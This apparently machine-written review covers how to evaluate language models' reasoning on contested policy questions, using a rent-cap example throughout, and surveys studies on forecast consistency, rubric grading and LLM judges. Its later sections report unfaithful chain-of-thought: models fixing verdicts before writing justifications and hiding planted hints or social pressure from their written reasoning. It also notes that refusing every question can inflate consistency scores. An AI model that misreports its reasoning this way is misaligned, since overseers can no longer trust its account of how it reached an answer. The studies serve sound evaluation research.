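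Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to make forecasts both more accurate and more logically consistent. They started with GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions, which it made with access to news searches. For each question, another model wrote three kinds of related question. Some asked about the opposite event, so the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. Others divided the possibilities into several outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The third kind formed a chain in which one event implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5 per cent of the vote also wins by at least 1 per cent, so the smaller margin can't be given a lower probability.

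GPT-5.1 answered each of these separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the whole group of forecasts and the reasoning behind each, and then revise the forecasts. The table compares this with other ways of adjusting the forecasts, with negative numbers showing improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations when probabilities should total 100% | Change in violations in chains |
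|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one improved the Brier score and the other made it worse. The most accurate method left some violations. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, the improvement in its Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from using the evidence in the reasoning to decide which forecasts to change, and arithmetic alone can't do that.

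### Refusals and repeated errors

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. It never contradicts itself if it refuses every question, and it can pass all four tests if it repeats the same mistake every time.

Refusals can inflate scores on some tests more than on others. VAL-Bench counts a pair as full agreement if the model refuses both prompts, and as halfway between agreement and disagreement if it refuses one. A model that refused everything should therefore score 100. It would fail Anthropic's even-handedness test, which requires helpful answers to both sides.

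Refusals do not appear to explain the high scores in the published VAL-Bench results. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused both prompts in 15 per cent of pairs and only one prompt in another 30 per cent. These two groups contributed about 30 of its 69 points, but it averaged about 71 on the pairs it answered, so refusing did not raise its score. Claude Sonnet 4 refused much less and averaged about 69 on the pairs it answered.

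Sonnet also often replied that it lacked the information to answer, which can work like a refusal. Even if every pair with such a reply had received full marks, Sonnet would average at least 52 on the remaining pairs, against 19 for GPT-5. Refusals therefore can't account for the gap between these two models, although Gupta, O'Shea and Barez say that refusals drive much of the variation between models.

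Giving the same number every time is a less successful way to pass the checks. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the check on the rent cap, because it gives "passes and building falls" no higher probability than "passes". It also passes when asked about opposite events, because 50 and 50 make 100. It fails when exactly one of three parties must win, because its probabilities total 150 per cent. A good set of logical checks should therefore include questions with more than two outcomes.

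No consistency test can catch a mistake if the model's answers all agree with it. The model with the outdated training text could give a 95 per cent chance that the Massachusetts initiative is on the ballot and a 5 per cent chance that it isn't, which correctly add up to 100. Full Fact found chatbots making errors that could be just as consistent, such as presenting old policies as current or describing rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Changing an answer can also improve it. Full Fact has written about Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. A chatbot that made this mistake one day and corrected it the next would be less consistent than one that kept repeating it, but more accurate.

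Inconsistency is a reliable warning when the facts have stayed the same, the questions are equivalent, and the change is larger than the model's usual variation between runs. On factual questions, inconsistency also gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions about housing law twice each, and it gives opposite answers to 20 of them. One answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. If the model had answered every question the same way both times, anywhere from none to all 200 of its answers could be wrong.

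Reasonable people disagree on value judgements, so opposite answers don't prove that either one is mistaken. But if a model supports the rent cap in one wording and opposes it in another that means the same thing, its verdict depends on the wording, which is not a reason for or against a cap.

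## How can an argument be graded apart from its conclusion?

Two people who disagree about rent caps can still agree that an essay misreports a study, draws a conclusion its evidence doesn't support, or ignores an obvious drawback. Graders can therefore mark a model's argument even when there is no answer key for its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites philosophy as evidence that this can work. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often accept that a particular argument is important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments rather than conclusions.

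### One argument and four criteria

Here is a short argument for a cap:

> The city should limit rent increases to 3 per cent a year. Of 65 studies of controlled rents, 56 found that controls lowered them, so every renter in the city will pay less. Some economists object that landlords will skimp on repairs, but those economists own their homes.

A grader could mark it with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

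| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the evidence accurately | Yes | The figures match Kholodilin's count |
| Draws only conclusions that the evidence supports | No | The 56 studies cover controlled homes, and other rents usually rise |
| Counts the main cost of its own proposal | No | It leaves out the likely fall in construction |
| Answers objections on their merits | No | It attacks the economists and never discusses repairs |

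The argument scores one out of four. No criterion depends on whether the city should cap rents, so a supporter of the cap could give the same marks as an opponent. A supporter could improve the argument by promising lower rents only to tenants in controlled homes, admitting that builders will probably build less, and proposing inspections to deal with neglected repairs, but an opponent's argument could score just as well.

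Some rubrics mix reasoning with persuasion. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compared models' ratings with those of experts, who had marked 320 arguments on 15 dimensions, including emotional appeal and whether the language suits the issue. A model could raise its marks on such a rubric by writing more moving prose, without reasoning any better.

### Choosing between two texts

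In the simplest method, a grader compares two texts without a rubric and picks the one that is better justified. Marcoci and colleagues (2023) tested whether these forced choices measure the quality of reasoning. Using problems with known answers, they checked how often graders chose the argument for the more accurate answer. Novices did so 62.2 per cent of the time and experts 74.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Graders also tended to prefer texts by larger teams, which novices chose up to 82 per cent of the time and experts up to 85 per cent.

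Agreement between graders was 71 per cent for novices and 81 per cent for experts. People who guess would also agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With *p_e* at 0.5, the novices' agreement gives a kappa of about 0.41 and the experts' gives 0.62.

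*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, the conference abstract of this work, reports that graders took less than 15 seconds on average. This keeps grading costs low, but graders working that fast may have relied on surface features such as length and layout. Some experts may also have recognised the right answer and picked the text that contained it. If the question is about rent caps, a grader might similarly pick the text whose conclusion they like. A researcher can avoid this by comparing only texts with the same conclusion, such as two arguments for a cap that one model wrote under different prompts.

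A forced choice shows which text is better but not what is wrong with the other one. The winner may also be bad.

### Criteria written for each case

*MoReBench* (2025) grades arguments in much more detail, using criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a gesture of care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed each list.

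The experts gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging one. For a question about a rent cap, an expert might give +3 for weighing the interests of current tenants against those of newcomers, +1 for explaining how the city would enforce the cap, and −3 for advising landlords to evict tenants before the cap takes effect. Scores range from 0, for a response that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100, for the reverse.

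An overall score can hide weak reasoning, because some criteria are much easier to satisfy than others. The researchers graded reasoning traces from 14 models, which satisfied between 72 and 86 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 27 to 65 per cent of those about logical process, which cover how a model weighs competing considerations. Anyone using such a rubric to study reasoning should report these groups separately.

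Two experts who marked the same responses reached a kappa of 0.75, a high level of agreement. But they only judged whether each response met the listed criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that other philosophers would have listed the same criteria.

*MoReBench* also tested whether its rubrics favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five others wrote them for the opposite one. The two groups' arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.56). The paper takes this as evidence that the rubrics don't favour either side.

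The test can't support that claim, because the researchers assigned the essays' conclusions at random. If every rubric gave ten extra points to whichever essay recommended taking action, the averages would still match, because about half of those essays would be in each group. A better test would measure the gap between the two essays' scores on each dilemma and compare it with the usual gap between two good essays that reach the same conclusion.

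The experts' best essays also earned only about half marks. They were about 500 words long, which is hardly enough to cover 20 or more separate points. A rubric this long measures coverage as well as reasoning, so a model that lists every consideration could outscore one that argues carefully about the three that matter most.

### Rating objections to a position

Cooper and colleagues grade single objections instead of whole essays. Each item in their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs a text that defends a position with an argument against it. Raters score the objection from 0 to 1 on several measures, including *centrality* and *strength*. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the objection refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives how much the objection weakens the position as a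 whole.

Suppose someone supports a rent cap because it would protect tenants, and adds that it would be cheap to run. Proof that the cap would be expensive would refute only a minor claim, so the objection might have a strength of 1 but a centrality of 0.1, for a product of 0.1. Evidence that many landlords would evade the cap might have a strength of 0.5 and a centrality of 0.9, for a product of 0.45. Under the rubric, a reader who had fully accepted the argument should lower their confidence in it by 45 per cent after seeing this evidence.

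Raters also score an objection's correctness, clarity, irrelevant padding, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. The rules stop critics from earning easy marks. "This policy could have downsides" should usually get no credit for strength unless the critic names one. An appeal to authority, such as "most economists oppose rent control", would get none either. That rule makes sense in philosophy, but on a factual question, such as whether rent caps reduce construction, agreement among specialists is evidence, and a rubric for policy arguments should allow it.

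To measure agreement, four to six people independently rated 52 objections and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They narrowed nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case they largely agreed on an objection's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This is the most direct evidence that people can grade an argument separately from its conclusion. But the raters worked closely together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

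One of the three large disagreements that remained concerned housing policy. The position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave this reply overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far anyone who proposes moving households must already have taken that right into account. Graders of rent-cap arguments could easily have the same dispute over "caps violate property rights", which supporters of caps have heard many times. One way to reduce such disputes is to include the best-known objections and replies in the text, so that graders know what the author has considered.

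Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments, with 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, the highest achievable score is estimated at about 85. A model with that score would account for 72 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.85²).

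Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and many have no second rating. A high score therefore mainly shows that a model agrees with one careful researcher. The arguments are mostly about philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI, with some about politics, so the dataset gives only indirect evidence of how well a model judges arguments about rent or immigration.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of LMCA, the consistency test ACCoRD and a set of decision-theory questions. If the last two have a ceiling of 100, the ceiling of the index is

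$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and loosely estimate that models will begin to reach LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027.

The index measures how well a model judges arguments, but Cooper and colleagues also have a way to test how well a model writes them. They ask one model for a new objection to a position in the dataset. They then give a second model the rubric and the existing objections with their ratings, and ask it to rate the new objection. They describe these ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index.

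### When graders disagree

A marking scheme doesn't guarantee agreement, even among professionals. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The answer's conclusion was acceptable, but it didn't name the good-faith exception that decided the case. One examiner gave it minimal credit for that reason, while another thought the exception was implicit in the reasoning.

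Three model graders scored the same answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3. Comparing the averages would suggest that models and people agree, and would hide the examiners' dispute over how many marks to deduct for a missing step. The rubric has to settle such a dispute by specifying whether a writer must state a step or may leave it implicit.

Some disagreements between graders remain even with a clear rubric because more than one score is reasonable. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, and warn that many studies force raters to choose a single rating. A researcher could instead let graders select every score they would accept. If one grader accepts 5 to 7 and another accepts 6 to 8, they disagree much less than they would appear to if they gave single scores of 5 and 8.

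Averaging several graders also helps. If *ρ* is the reliability of one grader's marks, from 0 to 1, the average of *k* similar graders has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

When *ρ* is 0.4, the average of five graders' marks has a reliability of 0.77. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, used five raters for each of 100 debates between a language model and experienced human debaters. The raters picked a winner and separately scored 11 dimensions. But averaging can't remove a bias that the graders share. The average mark from fifteen opponents of rent control would be very stable, but it could still be unfair to supporters.

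### Language models as graders

Detailed rubrics take people a long time to apply. Grading one model on the 500 public dilemmas in *MoReBench* requires about 11,500 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers compared model graders with human experts and reported each grader's worst F1 score across several groups of responses. GPT-5 scored 77.5 out of 100 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3. They chose gpt-oss-120b because it cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156 for GPT-5. Both made many mistakes on individual criteria. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of decisions, but a grader that consistently favored one model would still skew the results.

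In 2025, models were less reliable than a second expert on LMCA, though they have improved since. On 209 objections, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on a weighted average of the scores, while those of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.208.

The position in this example is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds like a textbook reply. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, since "all of her beliefs are true" covers her beliefs about what people ought to do. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus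 4 gave it 0.9 and called it an excellent critique.

Thinking for longer before rating made little difference to most models in 2025, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later found a modest benefit for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The paper measured how often graders put two objections to the same position in the wrong order, giving bigger mistakes more weight. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 when it answered at once and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

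In its main experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the experts' ratings. The training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus on objections Qwen had not seen. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad arguments. Before training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29 per cent of the worthless objections written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

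Qwen may have overrated the fluent, confident style of model-written text. But the dataset's makers had also used model graders to select some of the model-written objections, so graders may have been unusually likely to misjudge those. The trained model kept its advantage on reworded objections, so it hadn't just memorised the original wording, although it could still have relied on cues that survive rewording.

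### Do model graders take sides?

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this on questions without a consensus, including political ones such as whether the United States should give citizenship to children born there to undocumented immigrants. They first asked five models for their own answers, with "debatable" as an option. Then they had another copy of each model write a case for each side, and asked the original model which case was better or whether the two were tied. For all five models, ties were less common than neutral answers had been. The researchers alternated the order of the cases and limited each to 100 words, so order and length are unlikely to explain the result.

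Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality may be only a facade, but two opposing essays don't always deserve the same score. People who disagree about rent caps can still see that one of two 100-word essays is better argued, and a good grader should prefer that one. When the researchers replaced the essays with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave very low scores, which suggests that it was grading the arguments to some extent. A grader that preferred the same side even when that side had the weaker essay would be clearer evidence of bias. The models tested, which also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old.

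Some model graders seem to misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders with different leanings to score how far texts leaned left (positive) or right (negative). On average, they gave a left-leaning control text 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5, with little variation in the balanced text's scores. The graders may share a bias, or the text may have been less balanced than its writers intended, so agreement between graders didn't show that their zero point was right.

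### Known distortions and their remedies

Researchers can reduce the most common grading errors, but each remedy has a weakness.

| What sways the grader | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Set the same word limit for every answer | It can cut useful detail |
| Order | Grade the pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie | It doubles the cost |
| Style | Rewrite every text in the same plain style | The rewrite can repair or damage the argument |
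| Its own outputs | Use a grader from a developer whose models aren't in the test | Models from different developers can share a bias |
| The conclusion | Give it equally good arguments for both sides | People have to check that they really are equally good |
| A habit of giving the same mark | Replace broad scores with yes-or-no criteria | A yes or no can't show how well a text meets a criterion |

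Length is hard to correct for because long answers are sometimes better. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning about Romanian laws with the official explanations. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with answer length. The leading models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters, and a weaker group about 3,000. The grader may have been rewarding length, or the stronger models may have had more to say.

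*MoReBench* adjusts for length by multiplying each model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by its average number of characters. A model that scores 40 with 1,000 characters stays at 40, while one that scores 60 with 3,000 drops to 20. An answer three times as long therefore needs three times the marks to get the same corrected score, which is impossible if the shorter answer already scores more than a third of the maximum. The correction also changed the rankings within model families. The largest model came first in none of the five families compared before the correction, and in four of them after it. Grading answers of equal length avoids the need for such a formula.

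The order in which two texts are presented still affects current models' verdicts. A newsletter by Doroshenko reports that in one April 2026 test of position bias, the best of 27 models had an "order flip" rate of 19.8 per cent. If this is the share of verdicts that change when the two texts swap places, even the best model gave inconsistent verdicts about one time in five.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models for bias about international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader and tested no Anthropic models, so that the grader would not favor its own outputs. A second grader from another developer, GLM-4.7, produced rankings consistent with Claude's. When the researchers hid the names of the countries, the scores hardly changed. In Anthropic's paired-prompt test, by contrast, Claude graded Claude as well as other models.

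Hiding names is less effective with policy arguments. A researcher can remove party names from an essay on rent caps, but the reasons given will usually reveal which side it supports. Deleting the conclusion helps only a little.

*GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about Canadian law, requires its grader to work through the statute before reading an answer's conclusion, and to name a specific defect whenever it withholds a mark. Requiring a named defect would work well for arguments about rent caps, since anyone can check whether the defect is there. Working out the answer first keeps the grader from being persuaded by a wrong answer when a legal question has a correct one, but on a disputed policy it could lead the grader to form its own view and then mark down essays that disagree.

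Broad scores can also bunch so closely that they carry almost no information. In the Romanian study, the grader gave Llama 3.3 70B a 4 for its coverage of arguments in 97 per cent of cases, and never gave any answer less than 3. Narrower questions make this less likely. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates answers about politics and elections, breaks each broad quality, such as impartiality, into sub-questions for the grader. It also gives the grader the stance that the supplied evidence supports, so the grader doesn't have to rely on its own opinion.

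### The values in a rubric

A rubric can also favour some values over others. Under the rent-cap rubric above, anyone who doesn't count the cost of their proposal loses a mark, which suits people who judge policies by their effects. The effects may seem irrelevant to someone who opposes the cap because they think the state has no right to set prices, or to someone who supports it because they think everyone has a right to stay in their home. Both would lose a mark for their moral view, even if they argued for it well.

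The same problem affects expert rubrics. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32 per cent of the criteria for a helpful outcome in *MoReBench*, against 68 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers read traces from Claude models and found that the models often gave a detached analysis and suggested a compromise instead of concrete steps. Someone who wants an AI system to leave moral decisions to people might prefer this approach. More than half of the experts were from the United States, and experts from elsewhere might have chosen different criteria or weights.

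One reply is that both sides accept many of the criteria. Supporters and opponents of rent caps, for example, both complain when the other side misquotes a study or contradicts itself. Researchers can ask people from each side to approve the criteria before anyone sees the answers, and report separately any criterion that only one side accepts. They can also rewrite some criteria to allow for other moral views. The one about costs could become "counts the main cost of its own proposal, or explains why costs should not decide the question", so that someone who argues from rights could also meet it.

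Choosing how much weight to give each criterion involves values too, but researchers can check how much the choice matters. Suppose one model's answers meet the evidence criterion 90 per cent of the time and the objection criterion 70 per cent of the time, while another's meet them 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The first model scores higher whatever the weights. If the second model instead met the objection criterion 85 per cent of the time, the ranking would depend on the weights. With equal weights, the second model would lead by 82.5 to 80, but with 70 per cent of the weight on the evidence criterion, the first would lead by 84 to 81.5. Publishing the marks for each criterion lets readers apply their own weights.

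## Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it, though graders who apply a rubric to a reasoning trace usually assume that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what numbers of that size add up to. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

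A model can settle on an answer early because it processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. This produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which may already make "no" the likelier answer on the rent cap. The model may then write a trace whose studies and objections all lead to "no".

Suppose a model's reasoning trace weighs the likely fall in construction under a rent cap against the benefit to current tenants, and concludes that the city should reject the cap. The trace might get full marks under a rubric even if this weighing didn't decide the answer, in which case the marks would show only that the model can write a good case for a conclusion. If the weighing did decide the answer, the model should answer differently for a city where a cap would barely affect construction.

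Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful reasoning trace. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the trace must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. They concede that soundness isn't strictly necessary, and experiments on faithfulness mostly test the other three conditions.

### Four tests

| Test | On the rent question | Sign that the trace did not produce the answer |
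|---|---|---|
| Force an answer | Ask normally, then ask again with the reasoning left blank | Both answers are the same |
| Change the evidence | Remove the construction studies from the prompt | The verdict changes but the trace doesn't |
| Plant a hint | Add "A Stanford professor opposes the cap" | The verdict follows the professor, whom the trace never mentions |
| Swap the order | Ask for the verdict before the explanation, then after it | The verdict is the same either way |

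These tests compare a model's answers with one another rather than with an answer key, so researchers can use them on value judgements as well as facts. But researchers can't check the tests themselves against a known truth. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold standard for faithfulness exists and recommends using several measures.

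If a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, that result alone doesn't show whether the reasoning had no effect or independently confirmed a good first guess.

### A forecasting model with and without its reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained to predict news events. The questions have no list of options, and one is about which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. The researchers forced the model to answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section and the opening of an answer. They collected ten forced and ten normal answers to each question.

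The forced answer matched the model's most common normal answer on 67 per cent of the main question set, and on 64 and 56 per cent of two sets of Al Jazeera questions. The model could have named any court in the country, so matches this frequent can't be luck. Some mismatches may be random variation, because a smaller version of the model often disagreed with its own most common answer when reasoning normally. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4 per cent of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time.

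The researchers then tested the smaller version on 354 questions whose prompts included news articles. They removed one article at a time and measured how much the forecast and the wording of the trace changed. Of the 460 removals that shifted the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, 107 (23 per cent) changed the trace no more than rerunning the original prompt did. The researchers averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of those forecast shifts may be noise.

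They also planted a misleading article in the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81 per cent of the questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5 per cent. The removals gave a different result, which makes sense because a model can't mention an article it never saw. An unchanged trace after a removal therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model concealed anything.

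Sarfati and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether its forecast is right. Over all 1,792 changes to the evidence, shifts in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with shifts in the forecast, compared with 0.215 for the written reasoning. A rank correlation is 1 if larger shifts in one always go with larger shifts in the other, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

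The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the one for the trace covers only the 1,303 removals. The model usually cited the planted articles, so including them might have raised the trace's figure too. The measure of changes in the trace is also crude, because it compares words and characters and would barely register a change from "likely" to "unlikely". The study is good evidence that the wording of a trace reveals little about how much a missing article mattered, but the size of the probe's advantage is uncertain.

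### Easy and hard questions

How early a model reaches an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large reasoning models partway through their traces and forced them to answer. They also trained probes to predict the answer from the models' activations, and used another model to identify which answer the unfinished trace indicated.

On questions that mostly required recall, the probes and forced answers revealed the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved, where zero means they improved equally fast. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS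 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the model's written reasoning lagged behind its activations even on the science questions.

"Is rent control good policy?" is probably closer to a recall question, because the standard answers appear many times in training data. A question about what a draft law would do in one city, with the law and the city's vacancy rates supplied in the prompt, is closer to the science questions, so its trace is more likely to have shaped the answer. Boppana and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions with known answers, though, so applying their results to policy questions is a guess.

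### Verdicts before and after explanations

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared three protocols on a sample of these dilemmas. One asked for the verdict and then an explanation, and another reversed that order. The third kept the verdict first but moved the instructions into the system prompt.

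When an ordinary model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have produced the verdict, so anyone who grades the explanation is grading a justification. Asking four ordinary models to explain first changed 22.8 per cent of their verdicts on unedited dilemmas, whereas three runs of the same prompt disagreed on roughly 8 per cent of dilemmas. But moving the instructions while keeping the verdict first changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts. The changed verdicts may therefore reflect the models' sensitivity to any change in the prompt, rather than the effect of explaining first.

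The researchers also collected 9,831 traces from three reasoning models under the three protocols. They used a model grader to check the traces for early commitment, which means taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before giving both parties balanced consideration. They also used it to identify self-checking that could have changed the verdict, such as building the best case for the person about to be blamed.

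| Model | Early commitment | Strong self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| All three | 58.3% | 28.4% |

The figures for self-checking are unreliable. The paper reports in one place that 45.8 per cent of traces contain some kind of self-checking, and in another that 85.6 per cent do. People and the grader agreed only moderately on which checks were strong (kappa 0.58).

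Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explanations are rationalisations of a verdict, but early commitment alone doesn't show this. A trace in which the model takes a side at once and then defends it may faithfully record a one-sided process. If the model had settled on the verdict just as early but written a balanced discussion, the trace would have been less faithful and would probably have scored higher.

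Comparing models with and without reasoning further supports this conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols on 69.2 per cent of dilemmas with thinking on and 67.8 per cent with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so on 61.3 per cent, and its ordinary counterpart on 58.6 per cent. If the models were using the traces to work through the facts of each dilemma, one would expect the prompt's layout to matter much less.

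The two studies also interpret phrases such as "but wait" differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read QwQ-32B's frequent use of them as a performance that didn't make its verdicts more stable. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot, which suggests real uncertainty. Their evidence includes internal measurements, but it comes from different models and from questions with right answers. A grader therefore can't safely infer from the words alone whether a model was performing or uncertain.

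### One internal direction behind many judgements

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) describe how a verdict could control the reasoning. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction in which its activations varied most. The model's position along that direction had a correlation of 0.89 with its verdict. The same direction separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones, and true statements about the alphabet from false ones. It seems to represent something like general approval or agreement.

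To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, the researchers pushed the activations along it:

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *V* is the direction, and *a* is the strength of the push. When pushed towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was right. On a question about toads and frogs, it reasoned about how the animals differ when pushed towards "no" and about how biologists classify them when pushed towards "yes".

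Both the reasoning and the conclusion also moved with the push on 30 debatable statements about social issues, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. At full strength, 67 per cent of the arguments were still sound when the push was towards opposing the statement, compared with 37 per cent when it was towards supporting it. The difference may partly reflect the statements, since one was "Aliens have visited Earth." All eight models tested showed the same general pattern.

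Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning. Their experiment shows that an internal leaning can produce reasoning to match, including false claims, but it doesn't show that reasoning never changes the leaning. The push was applied during both the reasoning and the answer, so it could have changed each separately. A sharper test would apply the push only while the model writes its reasoning, then check whether the answer still changes. The experiment also used ordinary models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers say that longer reasoning remains untested.

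### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known tests plant a hint in the prompt. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, models often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but the pattern never appeared in the traces. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint and measured how often models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

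*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly double its earlier figure, but this isn't good evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading may have been looser.

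The choice of grader strongly affects the result. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got faithfulness scores of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. The table compares the method that was strictest overall with the most lenient, which searched for key phrases and sent the remaining traces to a panel of models.

| Hint | Strict method | Lenient method |
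|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Changing the method moved one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from first place to seventh, so rates from studies with different graders are not comparable.

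Under the strict method, models' written reasoning disclosed the influence of social pressure least often. This is a concern for societal questions because users often reveal their view or job before asking. A model might change its verdict on rent caps because the user is a landlord, yet discuss only construction in its written reasoning.

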